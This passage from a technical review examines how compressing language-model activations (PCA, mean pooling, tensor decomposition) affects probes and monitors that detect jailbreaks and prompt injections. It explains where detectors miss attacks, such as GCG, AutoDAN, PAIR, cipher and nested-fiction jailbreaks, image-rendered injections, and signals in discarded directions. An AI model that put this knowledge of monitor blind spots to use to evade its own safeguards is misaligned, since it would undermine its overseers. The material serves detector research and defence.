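Many language models have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the activation at certain tokens, often the first token of the text. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and their values can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Their main effect is to draw a large share of later layers' attention to the tokens that carry them.

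Even a rare value of this kind can dominate PCA, because variance depends on squared distances from the average. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 at 1% of tokens and 0 at all others. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If the activation has 4,000 other coordinates with a variance of 1 each, this coordinate accounts for 71% of the total variance. PCA will rank it first, although it can't be used to tell 99% of the tokens apart.

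Real models come close to this example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of nine models on Wikipedia text, and found shares from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Unusually large activations occurred at only 1.4 to 2.9% of tokens in the three models where the researchers counted them. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coordinate along the first component correlated above 0.999 with the activation's overall size (its Euclidean norm), so the component reflected little else. Training creates this pattern, since the first component never held more than about 5% of the variance in randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M.

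### Probes with and without the first component

The same paper tested how useful the dominant component is to a classifier. The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on four ordinary tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short texts. Each probe's input was based on the average activation over the first 64 tokens. One version used the full activation, another the activation with the first component removed, and a third only the first component. The accuracies below are averages over the four tasks.

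| Model | First component's share of variance | Full activation | Without first component | First component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% |

Two of the tasks have two classes, one has four and one has six, so random guessing would average 35.4% accuracy. The component with nearly all the variance therefore improved on guessing by three or four percentage points, and removing it did not lower accuracy.

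In five of the nine models, fitting PCA to all the tokens of ordinary text and keeping 95% of the variance would leave only that one component.

Keeping a fixed number of components avoids this outcome, but the explained variance then makes the retained components seem more complete than they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 65 components hold about 98% of the variance. Most of that is in the first component, and the next 64 leave 69% of the variance outside it unexplained. The researchers did not train probes on the first 65 components, so their results don't show whether a classifier would perform worse without the rest.

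The language model itself needs the first component. When the researchers replaced it in Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but the loss stayed at 2.60 when they used the average for each token position. Llama apparently relies on the component having its usual value at each position, and that value carries almost no information about the particular text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44 even with the position averages.

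The first component is useful for some purposes. The researchers also used ridge regression to predict how surprising the next token would be. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full activation explained 55% of the variation in surprise, but only 19% after they removed the first component. A likely reason is that the component marks the start of the text, where the next token is hardest to guess.

### The effect depends on the tokens and the layer

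How much this component affects a detector can depend on which tokens the detector reads. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In these two models, a detector that reads only the last token of a prompt would mostly avoid the problem. But the share fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Formatting also affects this share. When the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B without the special token that normally opens a text, the first component still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

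Mean pooling can reintroduce the huge values, and their effect on the average depends on the length of the text. A value of 1,000 at the first token adds 100 to the average of a ten-token prompt but only 20 to that of a fifty-token prompt. The leading component of mean-pooled activations may therefore largely reflect text length. If the attacks in a dataset are longer than the benign prompts, that component will seem to detect attacks. Kale and Vishwanath found the same kind of shortcut in prompt-injection benchmarks.

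Discarding a few outliers before fitting PCA can prevent this. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the 0.8% of activations that were more than ten times the median size reduced the first component's share of the variance from over 99% to about 3% at two of the three layers tested. The researchers did this to evaluate sparse autoencoders, but the same filter would work for PCA.

The first component's share of the variance differs as much between layers as between tokens. In Pythia-160M, it exceeds 90% in the middle layers but is only 5% in the input embeddings and 45% at layer 10. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. A designer who keeps 95% of the variance at every layer will therefore keep very different numbers of components from layer to layer, for reasons unrelated to the task.

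### Concept directions and the output vocabulary

Removing one oversized component leaves open where the useful directions lie among the thousands that remain. The broadest attempt to find out is by Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. They studied 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 27 concepts, such as male versus female, country versus capital, and present versus past tense. Each concept came with between 4 and 228 word pairs. They obtained a direction for each concept in three ways:

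- In all 17 models, they took the average difference between the final-layer activations of the two words in each pair.
- In three models, they used the sparse autoencoder latents that responded most differently to the two words.
- In two models, they used the weights of logistic-regression probes with a ridge penalty.

They compared these directions with the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row of length d per token. The rows vary much more in some directions than in others, so the matrix has its own variance spectrum.

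A concept vector's centre of mass in this spectrum is the share of the total variance held by the highest-variance directions that together contain half of the vector's squared length. A random vector's squared length is spread evenly across all directions, so half of it lies in the top half of the directions, which on average hold 0.758 of the variance. The difference vectors had an average centre of mass of 0.926, so on average half of a concept vector's squared length lay in the lowest-variance directions, which together held only 7.4% of the variance.

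Three models did not fit the pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, the centre of mass was 0.771 for both concepts and random vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B it was slightly lower for concepts (0.738 against 0.748), and in OLMoE-1B-7B much lower (0.620 against 0.736). At the other extreme, several Qwen models had values above 0.99.

For the other two methods, Acharya and colleagues report a score that is negative when a vector lies towards the low-variance end of the spectrum. Every result was negative, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because random vectors also score below zero, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random vectors scored −0.175, the probe weights −0.185 and the difference vectors −0.272, so the trained probes were barely further towards the low-variance end than random vectors.

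The researchers included the other methods because subtraction alone might create the pattern. The two words in a pair share much of their activation, and subtracting one from the other removes whatever they share. This is a fair concern when studying how a model represents a concept, but it matters less for a detector, because the difference between class averages is exactly the gap δ that a linear probe has to find.

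The study's main limitation is that it uses the spectrum of the output vocabulary matrix, whereas PCA uses that of the activations. Activations could vary a lot along a direction in which the vocabulary rows hardly differ, and vice versa. The 0.926 figure is therefore not a direct test of PCA truncation, and a designer can't use it to estimate how much a cut at 64 components would lose. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of the activations might have a different structure. They also caution that their concepts come from single words, so the result may not extend to something as abstract as honesty.

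One of their experiments tested classifiers trained on only part of a spectrum. They projected activations from 500 English sentences onto the 10% of directions with the most variance in the vocabulary matrix, and separately onto the 10% with the least, then trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech. Across eight models, accuracy was 55 to 64% with the high-variance directions, 51 to 63% with the low-variance directions, and 78 to 86% with the full activation. The high-variance directions did better than the low-variance ones in six models and worse in the two Qwen 2.5 models. Grammatical information was spread across the whole spectrum, with only a mild lean towards one end, and neither set of directions was an adequate substitute for the full activation.

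### A correctness signal spread over many components

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, used the spectrum of the activations themselves. They wanted to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, a probe predicts the ideal probability (1 for the right option, 0 for the others) minus the probability the model gave. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.6, the target is 0.4. If it gives a wrong option 0.3, the target is −0.3. To do well, a probe must find information about correctness that is missing from the model's answer.

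To see how many directions carry this information, the researchers reduced 4,096-dimensional activations to between 1 and 100 principal components and trained ridge probes on them. In the first five layers, three components held over 90% of the variance. But in every group of layers, the probes kept improving gradually with more components and had not levelled off at 100. A designer who stopped at 90% of the variance would have kept three components in those early layers and lost the improvement from the next 97.

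Even in the later layers, which did best, 100 components explained only 6 to 7% of the variation in the target. The comparison shows that the signal extends well beyond the first few components, but it included no ridge probe on the full activation, so it doesn't show how much of the signal lies beyond the hundredth.

Another experiment in the paper hints that some does. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the researchers trained a small neural network on the 128 outputs of each of the model's 960 attention heads. The best network explained 8.5% of the variation, and 100 components of the residual stream explained less than that. The comparison is loose because these networks were non-linear and the best of 960 results will be partly luck.

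Kazei's probes for correct answers, by contrast, changed little between 4 and 64 components. The two findings are compatible. Whether an answer is correct may depend largely on broad features such as the kind of question. Miao and colleagues removed whatever could be predicted from the model's confidence, which left only the subtler part to predict. A detector may face a similar difference between crude attacks, which are obvious from their topic or form, and attacks written to look ordinary.

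### True and false statements

A property can be visible in the leading principal components of one dataset but not in those of another. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements as true or false, recorded the activation just before each answer, and plotted these activations on the first two principal components.

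True and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", began to separate at around layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. True and false claims from two open-domain collections remained mixed at every layer. Long and colleagues explain that the city statements share one template, while the open-domain claims differ in vocabulary and sentence structure, and these differences dominate the directions with the most variance.

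The full activations still contained the information. Probes trained on simple templated statements could distinguish true from false open-domain claims, although none of these claims were in their training data.

However, the evidence that PCA failed comes from looking at plots, and the researchers did not train a classifier on the two components. The signal could also have been in the third component or the tenth, which a detector with 64 components would keep. Some of the overlap may come from the model's mistakes. Under a neutral prompt, the model judged 97% of the simple affirmative statements correctly but only about 75% of the open-domain claims, so a clean split would have been surprising in any projection.

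### Harmful and harmless prompts on two components

The best example in favour of PCA concerns whether a prompt is harmful, a property that matters directly for safety. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) recorded the last-layer activation at the final token of each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then fitted PCA to all 200 activations without using the labels. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-13b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two groups formed separate clusters on the first two components.

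The figures for Llama-2-7b-chat make it possible to estimate how well. The first component held 46% of the variance and the second 4%. Of the variance in these two components, 85.6% came from the difference between the group averages and 14.4% from variation within the groups. For two groups of equal size, the difference between the averages contributes a quarter of its squared length to the variance. Even if all the variation within the groups lay along the line between the averages, the separation would be

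Δ = √(4 × 0.856 / 0.144) ≈ 4.9.

With Gaussian groups of the same shape, this corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.999. Two numbers out of 4,096 were enough.

The choice of prompts helps to explain this success. The harmful and harmless prompts were similar in format and length, and Lin and colleagues point out that harmfulness then becomes one of the main sources of variation. PCA finds the right direction without labels because whoever assembled the prompts had already used the labels to match the two groups and make them equal in size.

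The difference between the groups accounts for about 43% of the total variance in these balanced data, but by the prevalence formula it would account for only about 3% if one prompt in a hundred were harmful and nothing else changed. That might still be enough to keep the direction among the first 64 components. Ordinary traffic also varies far more in topic, language and length than 200 matched prompts do, which would move the direction lower in the ranking of components.

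The result was weaker for Gemma-7b-it: the two groups overlapped more in the plot, and the difference between their averages made up only 8% of the variance in the full activation. Lin and colleagues conclude that this model does not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well, and attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training. But a small share of the variance does not imply poor separation. If the within-group variance along the line between the averages were 1% of the total, the separation would be √(4 × 0.08 / 0.01), or about 5.7, which is greater than the estimate for Llama-2-7b-chat. Only a classifier trained on the full activation could show how well the groups separate.

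The researchers also projected jailbreak prompts onto the same two components. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the plain harmful requests lay 5.5 units from the centre of the harmful cluster and 85 from the centre of the harmless one. Successful jailbreaks from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, lay on average about halfway between the clusters. Those from a third method, PAIR, lay about twice as close to the harmless centre as to the harmful one. Components that separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore be much less useful for detecting successful jailbreaks. Other directions could still contain traces of these attacks, but PCA on plain prompts would not be expected to rank those directions highly.

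### Task, layer and fitting data

The leading components are most likely to hold the signal when the property being detected is the main difference between the texts, as with matched prompts or statements written to one template. They are less reliable when the property is a subtle addition to texts that differ in many other ways. Detecting an injected instruction in a web page seems closer to the second case, since pages vary in topic, language and layout, and the injection may be a single sentence.

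The share of variance held by the top few components differs between layers. Where massive activations dominate, explained variance is nearly useless for choosing how many components to keep. Even where they don't, a layer with most of its variance in three components may carry a useful signal spread over a hundred. A number of components that works at one layer therefore needs retesting at another.

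The designer has the most control over the fitting data. Balanced, matched prompts help PCA keep the direction that separates them, and the choice of tokens also matters. The designer can check the first few components by correlating each with activation size and text length. A component that correlates strongly with either is probably not evidence of an attack. One such component does little harm among a fixed 64, but if the designer keeps just enough components to explain 95% of the variance, it can be the only one kept.

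## What compression does to jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

Few studies have measured how compression affects an attack detector. In the most detailed, *SALLIE*, researchers at the software company Intuit made PCA optional and used validation data to decide whether to apply it. Most other detectors that compress activations use one fixed size, which makes it hard to tell what they lose through compression.

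### How the nearest-neighbour detector works

The detector in *SALLIE* needs one pass of the input through the model and finishes before the model writes an answer:

1. Record the last token's activation at every layer in a chosen range.
2. Optionally, reduce each activation with a PCA fitted separately for that layer.
3. At each layer, find the k stored training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one, and calculate what share of them came from attacks.
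4. Average these shares over the layers, and flag the input if the average reaches a threshold.

On Gemma-3, for example, the text detector uses 3 neighbours at each of 17 layers. That gives 51 votes, and the detector flags the prompt if at least about 31 of them come from attacks.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models that accept both text and images: Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters), Phi-3.5-vision and SmolVLM2 (2.2 billion). They stored activations from about 44,000 benign inputs and 20,000 attacks, and grouped jailbreaks and prompt injections into one malicious class. The test set, which came mostly from other datasets, had 913 attacks and 600 benign inputs in text, and 646 attacks and 460 benign inputs with images.

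For each model, and separately for text and images, they tried 175 combinations of settings: five values of k, seven layer ranges and five PCA options (64, 128, 256 or 512 components, or no PCA). In each case, they kept the combination that missed the fewest validation attacks at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

| | Gemma-3 | Phi-3.5 | SmolVLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation | 2,560 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
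| Components chosen for text | 64 | 512 | 128 |
| Components chosen for images | No PCA | No PCA | No PCA |
| Text attacks missed, validation | 4% | 3% | 26% |
| Text attacks missed, test | 23% | 34% | 60% |
| Image attacks missed, validation | 23% | 15% | 29% |
| Image attacks missed, test | 29% | 0% | 72% |

PCA was selected for text on all three models but not for images on any of them. The full activation was also an option for text, so compression evidently did not hurt the detector's performance on the validation data.

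### How much the choice of PCA mattered

The evidence for preferring uncompressed images is weaker than it appears. The validation set had only 1,000 benign images, all from one dataset, so the 0.1% false-alarm limit allowed just one false alarm. One or two unusual images could therefore change a setting's threshold and how many attacks it appeared to miss.

For text, the validation set had 14,292 benign examples, but 98% were multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, which look little like the test passages. Gemma-3's false positive rate on text rose from at most 0.1% in validation to 6% in the test. The table shows similar increases in missed attacks. Shifts of this size could easily hide a difference of a few points between PCA settings.

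The test results do not consistently favour full activations for images either. The researchers also looked for settings that would work on several models. Using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, they chose 256 components for text and 512 for images, then adjusted only the threshold for each model. They applied the same settings to a newer model, Gemma-4-E2B, which had played no part in the choice. The results for images were as follows:

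| | 512 components: attacks missed (of 646) | 512 components: false alarms (of 460) | No PCA: attacks missed | No PCA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 294 | 0 | 189 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| SmolVLM2 | 499 | 1 | 464 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 | 23 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Detection on Gemma-3 was much better without PCA. On Phi-3.5, the compressed detector missed 16 attacks but avoided 49 false alarms, and it had a higher F1 score (0.99 against 0.96). The layer ranges also differ between the two settings, so PCA may not be responsible for either result.

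*SALLIE* plots missed attacks against the number of components, but the plot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Each point averages 35 text settings and 35 image settings, covering every value of k and every layer range. Nobody would deploy most of these settings, and a benefit for text could cancel out a loss for images.

One pair of reported results does isolate the number of components. For text on Gemma-3, the shared setting and the model's own best setting use the same k, the same layers and almost the same threshold:

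| Gemma-3, text | 256 components | 64 components |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed (of 913) | 205 | 212 |
| False alarms (of 600) | 26 | 36 |
| F1 | 0.860 | 0.850 |

With 64 components instead of 256, the detector missed seven more attacks and raised ten more false alarms. The 64-component version had done better on the validation data, so differences this small are probably within the noise of the selection. On Phi-3.5, missed text attacks fell from 384 to 313, with no extra false alarms, when the number of components rose from 256 to 512. But k also rose from 3 to 5, and either change could explain the improvement.

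### Why a nearest-neighbour test can miss a loss

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of this kind would be weak evidence about linear probes, because nearest-neighbour detectors make poor use of low-variance directions. Each direction contributes to the typical squared distance between two activations in proportion to its variance. If the kept components hold 95% of the variance, the dropped ones contribute only about 5% of the squared distance. Removing them hardly changes which neighbours are closest, even if one of them separates attacks from benign prompts perfectly. A trained linear probe could have given that direction a large weight. PCA does little harm to difference-of-means probes for a similar reason.

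The comparison between PCA and no PCA also varies more than the number of dimensions. Standard PCA, including the version in scikit-learn, the library the researchers used, subtracts the average activation before projecting, which affects cosine similarity. Suppose all activations share a common vector of length 100, and a new input deviates from it by (3, 0) in two other directions. One stored activation deviates by (1, 0) and another by (3, 1.5). Without centring, the second is nearer by cosine similarity because its deviation is a shorter distance from the new input's. After centring, the first is nearer because its deviation points in the same direction as the new input's. A cleaner control would centre the activations but keep all the components.

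The data used to fit PCA might also explain why images seemed to need more dimensions. The researchers fitted each layer's PCA to text and images together, and about two thirds of the examples were text. In their plots of the first two components, text and images occupy different regions. Some of the leading components therefore describe the type of input, which doesn't help distinguish a malicious image from a harmless one. The researchers did not try a PCA fitted to images alone.

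### Faster lookups and smaller files

Compression's effect on speed is much clearer than its effect on accuracy. Without PCA, the classifier's neighbour search for one image input on Gemma-3 took 1,024 milliseconds, about six times as long as the model's own pass over 1,000 tokens (174 milliseconds). With 64 components, a setting that *SALLIE* describes as nearly tied with the chosen one, the search took less than 50 milliseconds.

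It also reduced the stored activations for images from 10.4 gigabytes to about 0.3, in line with the cut from 2,560 numbers to 64.

A designer could reasonably choose the 64-component setting even if it missed a few more attacks. The selection kept whichever setting missed the fewest, regardless of speed. It therefore chose a setting with a tiny advantage in validation that made the neighbour lookup more than twenty times slower and the whole detector, including the model's own pass, about five times slower. The researchers used exact search, and they point out that approximate nearest-neighbour methods, like PCA, would speed up the lookup.

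### A complete failure that PCA did not cause

On Gemma-3, the detector missed all 140 prompt injections from one source, Astra. The researchers had rendered these text attacks as images, in a layout absent from the training data. On the same model, the detector missed only about 1% of the injections from another image benchmark, VPI-Bench.

This detector used the full 2,560-dimensional activation, so compression cannot explain its failure. The last token's activation may carry little trace of these attacks in the layers used. Alternatively, the trace may be there but too weak to meet the very strict threshold. With 11 neighbours at each of 17 layers, about 178 of 187 votes had to be malicious for the detector to flag an input, so an Astra image with 170 malicious votes would have been classified as harmless.

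Phi-3.5 caught all 140, also without PCA, but it needed only about 5 malicious votes out of 88 to raise an alarm. That low threshold helps explain its 49 false alarms on benign images. The difference between the two models may therefore be due as much to their thresholds as to their activations.

### Averaging over tokens

Mean pooling also compresses, by reducing hundreds of vectors to one. The researchers compared it with the last token on two models:

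| | Last token: false positive rate | Last token: attacks missed | Averaged tokens: false positive rate | Averaged tokens: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 6% | 23% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5% | 34% | 83% | 14% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0% | 29% | 2% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 11% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

On text, the averaged version flagged more than four out of five harmless inputs. Its F1 score was 0.72 on both models, lower than the 0.75 a detector would have scored by flagging every text in this test set.

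A plausible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that an injection is often only a small part of the text that contains it. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a passage of 180, nine tenths of the average comes from the original passage. The stored data contain both clean and injected inputs from the same source, so a clean passage may have many injected passages among its nearest neighbours. Exam questions would have few such neighbours, so a threshold set mainly on them could be far too low for ordinary passages.

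If this is right, the averaged activations might still rank attacks above benign texts better than the error rates suggest, and the main problem would be the threshold. Measuring AUROC would help to tell a bad threshold from poor ranking.

On Gemma-3, averaging activations across tokens instead of using only the last token cut the share of missed Astra injections from 100% to 24%, so the other tokens contained usable evidence of these attacks. But the total number of missed image attacks fell only from 189 to about 156, because averaging caught roughly 106 more Astra injections but missed roughly 73 more attacks from the other two sources. The last token and the average seem to hold different evidence, so a detector that used both might do better than one that used either alone.

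### Comparison with a projection learned from labels

The researchers also tested a detector that learns its reduction from labels, the nearest-neighbour version of Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) by Hua and colleagues. Its projection is a small neural network, trained to separate benign from malicious examples, that reduces each activation to 256 numbers. The detector then subtracts the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 40th-nearest benign one.

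Both detectors used the same activations and the same rule for choosing thresholds. The RCS figures below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| | F1, text | F1, images | False positive rate, text | False positive rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, *SALLIE* | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5, RCS | 0.88 | 0.97 | 32% | 9% |
| Gemma-3, *SALLIE* | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
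| Gemma-3, RCS | 0.74 | 0.83 | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLM2, *SALLIE* | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2, RCS | 0.14 | 0.25 | 7% | 1% |

On Phi-3.5, the learned projection, RCS, has the higher F1 on text, but this depends on the test set, in which 60% of the texts are attacks. If only one text in a thousand were an attack, RCS would catch about 940 of the 1,000 attacks in a million texts and raise about 320,000 false alarms. The other detector would catch about 660 and raise around 5,000 false alarms. Few services could review 320,000 false alarms, and both detectors' false positive rates are well above the 0.1% they had met in validation.

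The learned projection was also unstable. For text on Gemma-3, its F1 was 0.94 and 0.95 with two seeds and 0.32 with the third. The two good runs beat the label-free detector's 0.85, but the average was 0.74, which isn't close to the score of any run. A designer who trained the projection once could have got either the best detector in the comparison or a nearly useless one. Nearest neighbours with PCA don't have this instability.

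These results don't isolate the effect of using labels in the reduction. RCS also uses a non-linear projection and reads a single layer, whereas the other detector averages over many. In addition, the researchers who built the other detector ran RCS for the comparison. They did try RCS's own rule for setting thresholds, but RCS's average false positive rate on images then rose to about 90% on all three models. A direct test would replace PCA with the learned projection and leave the layers, neighbours and voting unchanged.

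### Tensor decomposition

Some detectors always compress activations and have no uncompressed version to compare against. Two studies by Kadali and Papalexakis use tensor decomposition, which compresses tokens and dimensions together instead of choosing one token or averaging over all of them.

A tensor is an array with more than two dimensions. For one layer, N prompts of T tokens each give an array of N × T × d numbers, where X[n, t, i] is the i-th entry of the activation at token t of prompt n. The method they use, called CP decomposition, approximates this array as a sum of R simple patterns:

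X[n, t, i] ≈ a₁[n] b₁[t] c₁[i] + a₂[n] b₂[t] c₂[i] + … + a_R[n] b_R[t] c_R[i].

Each pattern has three parts. The vector c is a direction in activation space, b describes how strongly the pattern appears at each token position, and a describes how strongly it appears in each prompt. The classifier receives only the a values, so each prompt becomes R numbers, one per pattern. With R = 20, a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096-dimensional activations is reduced from 409,600 numbers to 20.

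The decomposition uses no labels. It is usually fitted by minimising the squared error of the approximation, so, like PCA, it favours large variations. It is more restrictive than PCA in one respect, because each pattern must have the same profile over token positions in every prompt. An instruction hidden at token 30 of one text and token 300 of another does not fit a single pattern well.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, applied the method to 240 prompts in GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and 400 prompts in Mamba-2, a language model that uses a different mechanism instead of attention. They trained four kinds of classifier on the compressed prompts. The F1 scores of two of them show how much the results varied:

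| | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer output, layer 5 | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J, layer output, layer 27 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-J, attention output, layer 26 | 94.5% | 77.1% |
| Mamba-2, mixer output, layer 32 | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Mamba-2, mixer output, layer 63 | 81.5% | 81.0% |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can use non-linear patterns. Its 17-point lead on GPT-J's attention output shows that the compressed numbers contained evidence that a linear classifier couldn't use. If the classes were balanced, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than logistic regression scored on the fifth layer's output. Either that layer contained little evidence of jailbreaks or the decomposition removed the evidence. A linear probe on the full activations would have shown which explanation was right.

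Two other problems also call for caution. First, the researchers decomposed all the prompts together before splitting them for cross-validation, so the test prompts influenced the patterns, though their labels did not. Second, prompts of different lengths need padding to fit in one array, so a pattern concentrated at late positions could just measure prompt length. The study has no length-only classifier to rule this out. Kale and Vishwanath's result on prompt-injection benchmarks shows how much such a shortcut can affect a detector's measured performance.

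In a later study, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) fixed R at 20 and covered eight models, including base models, instruction-tuned models and a Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. They report that F1 scores were high on all eight and that the two kinds of prompt separated at early layers. They did not compare other values of R or train a classifier on uncompressed activations.

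They then used the classifier to intervene in the Llama model without safety training, skipping any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 benign requests. The 78% measures the whole intervention rather than the classifier's detection rate, because skipping layers may not stop a jailbreak that the classifier has recognised, and garbled answers counted as successes. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection and were mainly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. None were produced by automated optimisation.

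### TrajGuard's benign and malicious regions

*TrajGuard* compresses activations while the model is writing its answer. The paper found that many jailbreak prompts lie between the benign and malicious prompts in activation space, but that the activations move towards the malicious side once the model starts to comply. At each step, the detector averages the activations of the last three tokens at each of eight layers and projects each average onto 64 principal components.

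The benign and malicious regions are Gaussians fitted to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the benign region minus the distance to the malicious one, smoothed over tokens and averaged over layers. If the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks whether the answer so far is harmful.

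Truncation could matter more here than in a nearest-neighbour detector. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its variance, so a full-width version would use low-variance directions that the 64 components leave out. In the image experiment by Rippel and colleagues, a detector of this general type lost accuracy when PCA kept 99% of the variance. *TrajGuard* already stabilises its covariance estimates with shrinkage, which would also make a full-width version computable. Its sensitivity tests vary the smoothing window and the number of steps, but not the number of components.

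The full system cut the average attack success rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak from between 52 and 75% to between 2 and 10% on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. But much of its performance depended on the judge. Without it, the false positive rate on benign prompts for Vicuna-7B was 18.4%, compared with 1.0% for the full system. Distances in 64 dimensions were accurate enough to trigger a closer check, but not to be the sole basis for blocking answers.

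A further experiment gives a rough idea of how many attacks the compressed monitor missed. The researchers replaced the judge, which acts only after the monitor raises an alarm, with a stronger one trained on examples of the two hardest kinds of attack. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, fell from 16% to zero, so the monitor must have caught every DeepInception attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Attacks written in cipher still succeeded 7% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Mistral-7B. These rates are upper limits on the monitor's misses, because the judge may have let some attacks through. The monitor raised many false alarms to keep its misses this low, and a full-width monitor might have needed fewer.

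### A probe on one component

The most extreme compression in this literature comes from an older study. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, compared three probes on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters:

- a linear probe trained on the full activation
- a cluster probe, which assigns a prompt to the class with the nearer average activation
- a PCA probe, which reads only the first principal component and places its threshold halfway between the medians of the two classes.

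The harmful requests came from the benchmark AdvBench, and GPT-4 rewrote each as a safe counterpart, for example by changing "steal" to "protect" in a question about personal information. On Llama-2-7B, all three probes approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onward, with the linear probe slightly ahead. The test set was 30% of 400 samples, or 120 prompts, so a lead of one percentage point is about one prompt.

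Here, a single number did almost as well as 4,096. But the task suited PCA because the prompts were matched, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, so harmfulness was one of the main differences between them. The accuracy comparison also used only plain requests, not jailbreaks. When He and colleagues applied the probes to jailbreak prompts, the probes classified most types as safe in the early layers, and three types as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B. They did not train probes to recognise the jailbreaks themselves, because they were studying whether the model had been deceived rather than building a detector.

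The probes had similar accuracy but had found different directions. The researchers translated each probe's direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The PCA and cluster directions gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, while the linear probe's direction gave mostly unrelated fragments. This resembles Kazei's finding that a trained probe can point well away from both the leading components and the difference of means. The difference in direction did not affect accuracy on matched prompts, but it could on attacks that shift activations along one direction and not the other.

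### What a score shows without a full-width comparison

Of these studies, only *JailbreakLens* and *SALLIE* include a full-width control, and both controls are limited. One concerns plain harmful requests, and the other was part of a validation search with a classifier that is largely insensitive to low-variance directions. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* compares several sizes, but only up to 64 components.

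Even without a control, a compressed detector's score limits how much compression can have lowered it. The full activation allows at least the same score, because a classifier can compress it as a first step. The most that compression can have lowered the score is therefore the gap between it and a perfect score on the same test. For the random forest on GPT-J's attention output, with an F1 of 94.5%, this is at most 5.5 points. For logistic regression on the output of the fifth layer, it could be as much as 46 points.

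The floor describes what is possible with unlimited training data. A full-width classifier trained on 240 prompts might overfit and score lower than the compressed one. The floor also applies only to this particular test, so it is not very informative if a classifier can identify the attacks by prompt length or formatting.

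## What compression does to the detection of attacks and settings not seen in training

The designer fits a reduction once, to the attacks and benign prompts available at the time, and the detector never uses the directions that the reduction discards. It therefore cannot detect a new attack that shifts activations only along those directions. Its score on a fixed test does not show which later attacks it will miss.

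A linear probe on the full activation has a milder form of the same problem. With a ridge penalty, it gives zero weight to every direction in which the training activations do not vary. A probe trained on 231 activations of 4,096 numbers each therefore gives zero weight to at least 3,866 directions, even without PCA. Failures on new attacks can also have other causes. The detector in *SALLIE* used the full activation and still missed every injection from one unfamiliar source. Compression can help on new data if it removes cues that work only in the training set.

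### Jailbreak sources absent from the fitting data

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* presents Persist-3, a monitor that checks whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from known sources. A source is one attack method applied to one model. The monitor works as follows:

1. Project each prompt's activation onto at most 32 principal components, fitted to the pooled activations of the known sources.
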